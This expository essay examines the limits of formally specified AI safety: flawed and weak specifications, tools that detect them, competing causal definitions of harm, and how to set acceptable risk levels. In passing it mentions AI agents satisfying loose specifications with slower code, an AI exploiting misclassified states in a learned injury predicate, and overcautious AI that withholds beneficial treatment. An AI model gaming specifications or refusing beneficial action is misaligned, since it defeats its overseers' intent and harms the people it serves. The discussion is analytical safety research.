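The experiment is small and artificial. Most participants had little background in formal logic, everyone was new to the task, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that the numbers carry over to real robots. Still, the specifications had at most 49 symbols, making them much simpler than a real robot would need. Earlier experiments reviewed in the paper found similar difficulties among trained readers. Students on a specification course recognised the symbols of another formal language, Z, 89% of the time, but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. In a study of linear temporal logic, participants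 judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula, and they also had more trouble with sequences that didn't satisfy it.

In 2024, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, published a follow-up, *Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, which found that little had changed.

### Searching for a wrong program that passes

Software can do part of the search. The simplest check needs only the specification, not a program or a proof. Goldweber and colleagues wrote a tool of about 300 lines that checks whether the postconditions depend on the input and whether they constrain every part of the output. The first sorting specification fails because it never mentions the input.

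A tester can also try particular cases. For the sorting routine, Goldweber and colleagues take the input [42, 1, 500] and the wrong output [42, 500], and use the verifier to try to prove that the specification rejects this pair. The proof fails, but that might only mean that the verifier needs more guidance, so they next try to prove that the specification accepts the pair. This proof succeeds, which shows that the specification has a bug. The method finds a bug only if somebody thinks of a case that exposes it.

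Mutation testing generates cases automatically. Programmers have long used it to evaluate test suites by introducing small errors into a program and checking whether any test fails. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) uses the specification in place of the tests. One of its examples is a routine that returns the elements two arrays have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays. Deleting the lines that add elements to the result makes the routine always return an empty list, but Dafny still verifies it. The specification should also have required every element that is in both arrays to be in the result.

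Most verified mutants are not evidence of a weak specification, however, since a change to the code may leave its behaviour the same. Amaral and colleagues applied their tool to 794 programs, then examined 284 of the verified mutants by hand. They found five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines of code. That figure covers only the mutants they examined, so it isn't an estimate of how common weak specifications are overall.

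In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) removed most of this manual work by running the programs. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show weakness, their tool looks for a mutant that still verifies but gives a different output from the original on some input. Anyone can then check the result by verifying both programs and running them on that input. One routine in their data computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, while a mutant that always returns 0 also verifies.

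To show that a specification is strong, the tool uses Dafny to prove that any two outputs allowed for the same input are equal. Silva and colleagues obtained a certificate of strength or weakness for all 3,910 programs in two benchmarks, about 91% of them automatically. About 85% of the specifications were weak. The certificates contradicted 16.3% of the benchmarks' existing labels, including 20 of the 218 that people had assigned by hand. In 19 of those 20 cases, the annotators had called a weak specification strong. This looks like the bias that Siu and colleagues found, but the annotators may simply have called most specifications strong.

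Weakness in this sense is often harmless, and for a safety specification it is unavoidable. The thermostat's specification deliberately allows any temperature between 15 and 25 degrees. A strong specification can still be incorrect, because the only output it allows may be wrong. Searching for a wrong program that passes can therefore show people what a safety specification permits, but they still have to judge which of those behaviours are wrong.

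Goldweber and colleagues test a specification by making small changes to it, such as replacing ≤ with <, while leaving the program unchanged. Their tool discards a change if it makes the specification no stricter, or if any program would satisfy the result. Then it reruns the whole proof. If the proof still goes through, the program does more than the original specification requires, and someone has to decide whether the specification should require it too. For daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, one such change revealed that the specification would accept a server that answered every file write request with an error. The researchers found this in one or two hours, most of which they spent understanding the system. Of the 61 changes that survived across all their tests, they judged 13 to be false alarms. The method can miss errors that the program and the specification share, because it only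 looks for differences between the two.

People can check whether a specification is too strong or contradictory by trying to prove that no program could meet it. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a benchmark for AI coding agents. An agent that can't prove that its program meets a specification may instead submit a machine-checked proof that the specification is impossible to meet. It may also prove that several specifications, each achievable alone, can't all be met together. Such proofs help with a problem that Zhang and colleagues had in formalising learning theory, where they couldn't tell from repeated failed attempts to prove a statement whether it was false or just difficult to prove.

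### How often the checks find something

Goldweber and colleagues tested the specifications of six open-source verified systems and found ten bugs, at least one in each system. The developers confirmed all ten. The automatic check on inputs and outputs revealed five, proofs about particular cases revealed three, and mutated specifications revealed two. Two of the ten bugs were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, whose specification would have accepted an encryption routine that returned a single zero byte for every message.

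The researchers chose the six systems, all written in Dafny, and counted bugs per system, not per specification or per line, so their count doesn't show that every verified system has a faulty specification. It also doesn't measure how often verified programs misbehave. For all five bugs that the automatic check exposed, the code appeared to be correct, and the danger was that a later, faulty version would also pass. But such gaps can do harm. Goldweber and colleagues mention that in January 2022 Notional Finance found a flaw in a verified contract, already in use, that would have let someone spend the same money twice. Part of the specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed it.

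AI-written specifications contain errors too, even after heavy filtering. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had language models write Lean specifications and programs for 3,037 programming practice problems from the website LeetCode. Each problem has two postconditions, one that describes correct outputs mathematically and one that a computer can run on test cases. The researchers kept only files that compiled, passed the tests and satisfied AI judges. They then tried to prove that the two postconditions always agree, which exposed errors in 31 problems, or 1%.

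Human reviewers checked every component of 300 of these problems and found further errors in 21. An attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more. In nine cases, both postconditions reflected the same misunderstanding of the problem, so proving that they agree can't reveal the error.

The rate of 22 in 300, or about 7%, covers problems with a mistake in any component, which could be the program rather than the specification. It was measured after filtering, and only about a third of the problems had passed every stage at the first attempt, so the models' first drafts were much worse. LeetCode problems are also short and come with test cases, advantages that someone writing a safety specification for an AI would usually lack.

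In Vero's benchmark of 2,705 specifications from 43 software projects, attempts at disproof revealed several errors that the authors' review had missed. This check can find only specifications that conflict with a program, with each other or with themselves. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish that a specification is complete or means what it should. Successful proofs don't establish this either. The best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications for programs it had written itself, which shows only that those specifications can be met. In five cases, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that also satisfied every specification, evidently because none of them required the program to be fast.

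Software can pass thousands of proofs and still contain a mistake that none of them cover. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a large collection of security software written by AI agents, for which a verifier proved all 49,280 obligations. One component implements FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number for all of them, which is correct only for the smallest. The code passed every proof, as well as the official test cases for the smallest version. Only the test cases for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

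The proofs were correct, but for FrodoKEM they established only that the program would never crash in certain ways, such as by reading outside its memory. Nobody had specified what the encoding should compute. The same thing happened with SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, where the agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, and the opening exchange between the two computers apparently did too, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The count of 49,280 proofs therefore measures how much checking the verifier did, not how many properties were missing from the specifications.

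### Who can say that a specification is right

Lahiri argues that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". People can test a program against its specification, but they have nothing comparable to test the specification against, because what the user wants exists only in the user's head.

Lahiri proposes asking the user better questions. People can test a specification against examples of correct behaviour even before a program exists. It should accept every correct pair of input and output, and reject the pair when the output is changed to a wrong one. Expert reviewers had labelled a specification for common elements "strong", but testing it with wrong outputs exposed the same error that Amaral and colleagues describe.

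When examples are lacking, a system called TiCoder gets them from the user. It asks a language model for several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows these cases to the user one at a time. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, the user might see [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the proposed answer [2, 2], and reject it because the 2 should appear only once. TiCoder then discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a trial with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could similarly generate cases on which two candidate safety specifications differ.

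The trial was small and used benchmark problems, but the gain was large and is consistent with the experiment by Siu and colleagues. People are poor at working out everything a formula permits, but much better at saying whether they want one concrete result. Siu and colleagues had proposed pairing specifications with examples, or asking people which of several specifications is valid.

If every candidate contains the same misreading, they never disagree about it, and the user never sees the case that matters. The nine shared misunderstandings in the LeetCode problems escaped automatic checking this way. Showing people cases is also a return to output evaluation, although a much more efficient kind, since the software picks the informative cases and each answer settles a whole class of behaviour. It works for shared elements because any developer can see what the answer should be, but someone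 asked whether a proposed change to an electrical grid is acceptable may not know.

Lahiri's claim is also a little too strong. In Philipp's project, a published standard with official test cases exposed the FrodoKEM error, and a rival implementation exposed the SSH error. Nobody needed to consult a user, because other people had already recorded the intention. Software can also show without anyone's help that a specification is contradictory or ignores its input. But it can't confirm that a specification is right when no independent record of the intention exists, and a new safety rule for AI would normally have no such record.

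### Whether an explicit specification is easier to audit

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that specifications are hard to write, but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what a system should aim for. A reward model trained on human ratings is one such statement, and people typically can't interpret it. Regulators and other outsiders can at least challenge an explicit specification or an explicit world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest conservative specifications, which forbid some safe behaviour to be sure of excluding anything unsafe.

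The evidence gives this reply little support if auditing means reading the specification. Most people in Siu's experiment missed flaws in short formulas, and even expert annotators mislabelled about one specification in eleven. But the experiment doesn't show that a trained disposition would be easier to judge, because the participants didn't judge the same robots by watching them.

The reply is more convincing if auditing includes the tools. Goldweber and colleagues were not experts on the six systems, yet they found flaws in the specifications of all of them, sometimes within hours. They could do this because people can alter a specification, negate it and run it through a prover. There is no established way to do the same with a disposition that training has spread across billions of numbers in a neural network. Auditors of such a network mostly have to sample its behaviour and hope the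 sample is representative. A specification also stays the same until someone edits it, so different groups can examine it with different methods and their findings accumulate.

Making a specification more conservative only helps with quantities that somebody has already thought to include. Narrowing the thermostat's range from 15–25 degrees to 18–22 would protect the room against a thermometer that reads three degrees low, but it would do nothing about humidity, which the specification doesn't mention. Similarly, replacing ≤ with < in the first specification for the sorting routine makes it stricter, but it still accepts an empty list.

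A specification can be conservative about omissions too, if it lists what a system may do and forbids everything else. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar idea, which is to require that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Under such a rule, whatever the people writing it forget to consider stays forbidden, so their mistakes tend to make the specification too strong, and users notice when a system refuses to do something useful. But an AI that runs an electrical grid has to influence the outside world, so its specification would need exceptions, and an exception that is too broad is as hard to spot as any other weakness.

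## Defining harm in a formula

A specification for a DNA synthesiser does not need to define harm, because it only needs to list the pathogens that the machine must never make. Nobody can write such a list for an assistant that gives advice about medicine, money and family quarrels. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore think that general-purpose systems may need specifications that use a broad definition of harm. They also point out that harm is vague, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A formula must still classify those cases as harmful or not, so whoever writes it takes a side in a moral dispute, perhaps without noticing.

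Dalrymple and colleagues take their definition of harm from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) and call it "just a starting point". Halpern co-wrote both papers. The main competing definition is in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022).

### Two formulas

Both definitions use a causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each one that computes its value from whatever directly influences it. To find what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, one replaces the equation for the action with a fixed value and recalculates everything that depends on the action.

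Beckers and colleagues add a utility *u*, which measures how good each outcome is for the person concerned, and a default utility *d*, the level that this person could normally expect. Suppose someone does *x* and the outcome is *o*. The action harmed the person if

1. *u*(*o*) < *d*, and
2. there was an alternative *x′* such that doing *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than some outcome *o′*, with *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o′*).

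So harm means causing an outcome below the default when a better one was available. In a companion paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount as

max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o′*)) − *u*(*o*)),

using the alternative that makes it largest. For example, Alice's restaurant bill is $100 and the customary tip is $20, but she has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $5, she hasn't harmed the waiter, because she could do no better. If she leaves $1, the harm is equivalent to $4 rather than $19.

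Richens and colleagues use a default action *ā* instead of a default utility. Leaving out the context for simplicity, the harm done by action *a* with outcome *y* is

*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*y′* | *a*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y′*) − *U*(*y*)).

The sum runs over every outcome *y′* that the default action might have produced, and *P* is the probability that it would have produced *y′*, given what actually happened. The result is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, counting cases where they would have been worse off as zero. An AI can then maximise *U* − *λh*, where *λ* is the extra weight given to harm.

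The default action is a counterfactual baseline, the alternative course of events against which one measures harm. Neither group gives a general rule for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues write that reasonable people can disagree about the choice, and they consider this flexibility an advantage.

### One disease, two baselines

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, so half of those die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

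Computing harm also requires knowing which patients would have survived with each treatment and which would have survived with none. Richens and colleagues assume three independent traits: 50% of patients are robust enough to recover unaided, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

If the baseline is doing nothing, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after receiving it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it. Half of them would have recovered without treatment, so it harms 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of patients. This fits the observation that doctors prefer treatment 1.

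Now suppose that treatment 1 is standard care and serves as the baseline. Of the patients who die from treatment 2, 80% would have survived with standard care, so treatment 2 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients. Without treatment, half of the patients die, and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of those who die, so withholding it harms 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

| Choice | Patients who survive | Harmed, compared with doing nothing | Harmed, compared with standard care | Harmed, as Beckers and colleagues define it |
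|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 30% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 16% | 20% |

The disease, drugs and patients are the same under both baselines. But if a specification let an AI doctor harm at most 5% of patients, the doctor could leave everyone untreated under the first baseline but not the second.

Beckers and colleagues object to the "do nothing" baseline because, under it, a hospital that never treats anyone would harm nobody. In the last column, they compare each choice with all the others and set the default utility at being cured. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients, the ones who die but would have survived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including those the disease would have killed later. Giving no treatment harms 46% of patients, because 92% of those who die would have survived with at least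 one of the drugs.

Richens and colleagues reply that it is odd to call treatment 1 harmful when no patient does worse with it than without it. Doctors usually compare a drug with a placebo, and if another drug would have worked better, they call the first one less beneficial. This describes well how people talk about drugs, but a safety specification is used to judge decisions, and an AI that withholds a cure has made a bad decision. Richens and colleagues can account for this by using standard care as the baseline, but someone has to know to choose that baseline.

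No baseline in the table makes treatment 1 look worse than treatment 2. The baselines differ mainly in how they rate doing nothing, which is what a very cautious AI would do most of the time. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of ARIA's research programme, gives an example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". That baseline is sensible for an AI that advises the operators of an electrical grid, because if the AI does nothing, they carry on as before. But if the AI runs the grid itself, doing nothing might cause a blackout, and almost anything else it did would look harmless by comparison.

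The percentages for harm also assume that being allergic and being robust are independent traits, which no clinical trial can confirm. A trial can show that 50% of untreated patients survive and that treatment 2 kills 20%, but it can't show how many of those killed would have survived untreated, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. Compared with doing nothing, treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients if all the allergic patients were robust, and nobody if none of them were. Both possibilities fit the trial results equally well, so the independence assumption belongs to the trusted base.

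### How much extra weight harm should get

Suppose treatment 2 is the only drug available, and an AI doctor measures harm against doing nothing. Treating a patient scores 0.8 − 0.1*λ*, while leaving the patient alone scores 0.5. If *λ* is above 3, the AI leaves everyone untreated, and 30 more patients in every hundred die. Such values are plausible, since Richens and colleagues use 10 and 100 in an example about the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole.

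Statisticians have objected to this way of choosing treatments. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call a similar proposal by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others "dangerously misguided" and defend the standard practice of comparing each treatment's expected results. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) concludes that when the outcome is death, policies chosen by counterfactual harm will generally let more people die. But Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

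If *λ* is zero, the conflict disappears, because expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between an action and the default. People who set it above zero are deciding that a death caused by the doctor is worse than a death caused by the disease. Many people believe this, and acting on it can sacrifice little benefit. In the aripiprazole model, a slightly lower dose than the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. But choosing *λ* is a moral judgment about how many lives to give up to avoid causing a death, and a reader could easily mistake it for a technical setting.

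### Hard cases from philosophy

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so a simple comparison with what might have happened implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict by setting Robin's default at having no clubs. If Robin were Batman's caddie and had received new clubs every season for years, they would set the default higher and conclude that Batman harmed him. They likewise say that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he could expect one, but not in much of Europe. The equations and utilities are identical in both places, so somebody has to know the local custom to reach the verdict.

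Richens and colleagues describe a variant that is a problem for defining harm with a default utility. Eve plans to rob Bob, but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who doesn't know about the plan and owes Bob nothing, decides not to give him her clubs, and Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default utility must be higher than his utility after it. But then Alice has harmed him too, because he ends up below that default and would have been better off with her clubs. Default actions avoid this problem, since the defaults can be that Alice keeps her clubs and Eve doesn't rob people.

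All simple comparisons have trouble with harm that would have happened anyway. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Compared with what would have happened otherwise, the bombing made the refugees no worse off. A specification based on this comparison would excuse an AI for any damage that somebody else was about to do.

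Beckers and colleagues avoid this with a more refined definition of causation, which lets us change the action while holding other facts as they actually were. The rebels did not kill anyone. If we hold that fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees survive, so the bombing caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues get a similar result by measuring harm only along selected causal paths, in this case ignoring the bomb's effect on the rebels. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers can choose the paths to get the verdict they want.

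The definition from Beckers and colleagues leaves less to the modeller, but it can blame the wrong person. In an example from Richens and colleagues, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead, so nothing the officer could do would have helped. But the second sniper did not in fact shoot, and if one holds that fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the definition the officer harmed the soldier. Beckers and colleagues also show that the time needed to check their definition probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect the models to be small in practice, which seems optimistic for the world model of a very capable AI.

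The verdict can also depend on which options somebody put in the model. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car, and its passenger, Bob, is hurt. The manufacturer's model has two options, swerving and carrying on, and carrying on would have been worse for Bob. Bob's model has a third, in which the car alerts him and he steers to safety. Beckers and colleagues distinguish harm from "strict harm", which requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. Bob has suffered strict harm in his own model, but not in the manufacturer's. The formula shows exactly where they disagree, but people still have to settle whether Bob could have avoided the crash.

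### Several people, and what they agreed to

The obvious way to judge a policy that affects many people is to add up the harms. Beckers and colleagues show that the default matters here too. In one example, five patients will die without organ transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing a healthy passer-by, Billy. Maximising total utility favours killing him. Beckers and colleagues instead take the default to be that everyone stays in their current state of health, and conclude that killing Billy harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

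But this works only if the patients' "current state" includes the fact that they are dying. If their default is being alive, as Billy's is, dying leaves them worse off than their default, and the hospital could have prevented it. Leaving Billy alone then harms five people, while killing him harms one. To protect Billy, somebody has to decide that he is entitled to go on living and that the patients are not entitled to his organs, then choose the defaults accordingly.

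Adding up harms also ignores who suffers them. A policy that harms 1,000 people at random seems different from one that harms 1,000 members of a poor minority. Beckers and colleagues suggest a penalty *α* whenever the average harm within a protected group exceeds the average for everyone by more than *β*. People have to choose both numbers and list the protected groups in advance.

Neither formula has a term for consent. If two patients die in the same kind of operation, one having agreed to it and the other having refused, the causal model can be identical for both. A modeller could lower the default for the patient who agreed, or count unwanted surgery as part of a worse outcome, but would have to think of doing so. Beckers and colleagues come closest to the issue when they describe the dispute over whether a doctor who performs euthanasia harms the patient as a disagreement about the default.

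A patient's wishes can also enter through the default. In another of their examples, a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery offers a full cure, with utility 1, but carries a small probability *p* of death. If the patient finds anything short of full health unacceptable, the default is 1, so the drug does harm of 0.5 and the surgery does expected harm of *p*. If the patient has grown used to life on the drug, the default is 0.5, so the drug does no harm and the surgery does expected harm of 0.5*p*. The default reflects what the patient wants, but it doesn't account for consent. A patient who wants full health may still refuse surgery, and with a default of 1, a doctor who respects the refusal counts as doing more harm than one who operates anyway.

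### Doing without a general definition

The simplest way to avoid a general definition of harm, which needs many moral choices, is to set limits for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest rules of lawful driving for self-driving cars, and a limit on how dangerous a molecule may be for automated medical research. People then have to judge which dangers matter in that use and where to set each limit. This is easier than defining harm for every situation, but the limits can be quite arbitrary. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers of a safety argument from Google DeepMind found no definition of "severe harm" in it and had to make their own. They chose more than a billion in economic damage, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. New York's RAISE Act, which they consulted, sets the threshold for "catastrophic"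 harm at 50 people killed or severely injured, so an accident with 60 deaths and little damage would be catastrophic under the law without meeting the reviewers' definition of severe harm.

Designers can also describe the event they fear in ordinary language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes this and calls the choice of event "a normative decision" that people should make. The proposed system considers several interpretations of the description so that it can err on the side of caution. A guardrail then estimates how much more likely the event becomes if the AI releases an answer than if it withholds it. This avoids defining harm but brings back the "do nothing" baseline, which here means withholding the answer.

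A third approach, common in robotics and control engineering, is to forbid regions of the state space, the set of all situations the modelled system can be in. The thermostat's specification works like this, and it needs no default or counterfactuals. People only have to choose the variables and the boundaries, which engineers have long done for drones and other machines.

The drawback of such a specification is that it ignores causes. In the medical example, 20% of patients reach the forbidden state, death, under either treatment, so the specification can't distinguish a drug that fails to save people from one that kills them. Richens and colleagues prove a more general result. Under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, there is some change in the environment after which an AI maximising that objective may choose a more harmful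 action over one that is at least as good for the user. Retraining doesn't help, and the result covers rewards learned from human feedback. Anyone who accepts their definition of harm therefore has a reason to prefer specifications that refer to a causal model over output evaluation. The theorem gives no such reason to people who, like Dawid and Senn, care only about how many patients survive.

Some concepts are hard to express even as regions. Nobody can write down, for example, which arrangements of a human body count as an injury. At level 4 of the scale of specifications, a neural network trained on examples that people have labelled supplies the definition. The specification might be **G** ¬*injured*(*s*), or "nobody is ever injured", where *s* is the state and *injured* is the network. A proof then shows that the network would never classify a modelled state as an injury, which is not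 quite the same as showing that nobody gets hurt.

Human judgment enters such a learned predicate mostly through the labels. Someone has to decide whether a bruise or a panic attack counts as an injury, and the network extends those decisions to unlabelled cases. This is a more favourable form of output evaluation. The raters judge people's conditions instead of an AI's arguments, and they can take their time because they work before the AI acts and their labels can be reused. No AI has shaped the material to win their approval, although an AI that plans against the finished network may find states that the network misclassifies.

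Training on more examples does not always settle what the raters meant. Dalrymple and colleagues note that when researchers infer a reward function from human behaviour or feedback, most kinds of data fit several different functions, however much is collected. Training a network to recognise "injury" is easier than training one to capture everything people value, but auditors still couldn't read the network as they can read a temperature limit. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a more ambitious predicate, which would predict how a group of wise people would judge an outcome, though somebody would first have to choose those people.

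## Setting the acceptable level of risk

The guarantee for the three heated rooms held for 15 minutes with a probability of at least 0.875. That may be enough for an office, but it would be far too low for a vaccine store. A verifier can bound the probability that a system breaks its specification, but people have to decide what probability they will accept.

Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk must also specify the period it covers, the severity of the harm, and the number of people exposed. If each of the 96 quarter-hours in a day independently carried a guaranteed probability of 0.875, the guaranteed probability for the whole day would be 0.875⁹⁶, or about 3 in a million. Severity matters because a fire is much worse than a room at 30 degrees. Someone must also choose a confidence level. The guarantee that the researchers derived from sampled data alone held with 99% confidence,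 so anyone relying on it also accepts a 1% chance that the data were misleading.

### Where other industries got their numbers

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known figure for acceptable risk, which comes from US aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, decided that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

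European guidance on the equivalent rule explains the reasoning. Historically, about one serious accident happened per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators judged this level of safety good enough and decided that new designs should do no worse, so they set a limit of one accident per ten million flight-hours from all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which the guidance calls an arbitrary assumption, and divided the limit by 100 to get one per billion flight-hours for each failure.

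The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from risks that people already faced. In 1986, after workshops and public comment, it decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from accidents. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, so the goal was an added risk of no more than about 1 in 2 million per year. The commissioners took the accident rate from statistics and used their own judgment to decide that a 0.1% increase was insignificant.

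Britain's guidelines on tolerable risk grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985. The inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, publish such guidelines. The regulator took a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the most that any large group of workers should bear, and argued that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the resulting limits for nuclear plants make a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Operators must make any risk between these limits "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means reducing it further unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

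A guaranteed-safe AI system with a single threshold would lack this middle zone. Its verifier would approve a plan just inside the limit even if a slightly slower plan were a hundred times safer. Regulators could add a duty to look for safer plans, but somebody would have to judge case by case what is reasonable.

All these limits treat one kind of harm at a time. A frequency–severity curve covers accidents of every size by giving the highest acceptable frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill *N* or more people:

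*F*(*N*) = *C* / *N*^α

*C* sets the overall strictness, and α sets how much stricter the limit becomes as accidents get bigger. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to be able to impose such a "societal risk curve" on AI developers. In 2001, the UK regulator proposed one point on a curve. It considered the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site intolerable if the expected frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Analysts commonly extend that point into a curve with α = 1. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites uses α = 2.

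| Deaths in one accident | UK point, extended with α = 1 | Dutch guideline, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10 million per year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1 billion per year |

For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the two curves differ by a factor of 10,000. Much of that difference comes from the exponent α, which is a moral choice. People who favour a steep curve can argue that a disaster destroys whole communities as well as individual lives. Their opponents can reply that a death is equally bad whether or not others die the same day, and that a steep curve diverts money from preventing common accidents to preventing rare ones. For AI, α could matter more than anything else in the formula, because the accidents people fear most are far larger than any in the table.

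### From a yearly limit to a limit per action

Suppose a regulator applies the UK limit of 1 in 5,000 per year to an AI that runs a chemical plant. The AI takes 1,000 actions a day that could in principle cause an accident killing 50 people, or 365,000 a year, and a verifier has to approve each one. If every action has the same small probability ε of causing the accident, independently of the others, the probability of a year without one is (1 − ε)^365,000. The probability of an accident is then about 365,000ε, so the limit per action is

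ε ≤ 0.0002 / 365,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one in 1.8 billion.

Now suppose that a million sites use the same AI and the yearly limit stays the same. If the limit applies to each site, the limit per action doesn't change, but society should expect up to 200 such accidents a year, with at least 10,000 deaths. If it applies to all the sites together, each action can carry a risk of at most 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

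A limit per site can be defensible. Aviation's limit is per flight-hour, so the number of accidents it permits grows with traffic, and most people accept this because the benefits grow too. But the UK regulator was thinking of a limited number of large industrial sites, and software can spread to a million places in a week. A regulator who adopts a limit per site for AI should therefore at least calculate the total risk it allows across all sites.

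Dividing a yearly limit this way is safe even when failures are not independent, because the sum of the probabilities of separate failures is never less than the chance of at least one accident. But the sum does not show whether 200 accidents would happen one at a time or all at once.

A bound of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ also holds only relative to the world model. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model omits some route to an accident, that doubt is so much larger than the verified risk that tightening the proof further is pointless. According to a footnote in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per action, this guarantees only a 69% chance that the plant's 365,000 actions in a year are all safe. Whoever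 sets the limit on accidents therefore also has to set a standard for confidence in the model, and evidence that the model meets that standard is much harder to get.

### Whose risk the limit measures

If an AI operates a dam above a valley of 10,000 people, and its decisions give each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying per year, their risk is ten times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. Averaged over a country of 10 million people, the same ten expected deaths a year are a risk of 1 in a million per person, the level those regulators call broadly acceptable. An operator could report the national figure without making an arithmetic error. The US nuclear goals prevent this dilution by referring to people who live near the plant.

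A limit on each individual's risk can be too lenient when a system affects everyone. A one-in-a-million risk of death per year is negligible for any one person, but if an AI imposed it on the world's 8.2 billion people, about 8,200 of them would die each year. The same limit would also permit a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies at once, because each person's risk would be the same. A frequency–severity curve distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't protect a small group exposed to high risk, because it counts deaths without regard to who dies. A specification for a widely used AI probably needs both kinds of limit.

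### What the rules for advanced AI require

None of the main rules and frameworks for advanced AI sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the estimates a major advance, because companies usually only compare test results with capability thresholds.

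But an estimate may be as vague as "moderate", and the companies write their own acceptance criteria, though they must define these as measurable tiers of capability and add a safety margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the timing as the main safeguard, because a company that has fixed its criteria in advance can't quietly relax them just before a release. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, chaired one of the working groups behind the code, which lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as an example of a safety measure. A company that produced such a guarantee would still have no official number to compare it with.

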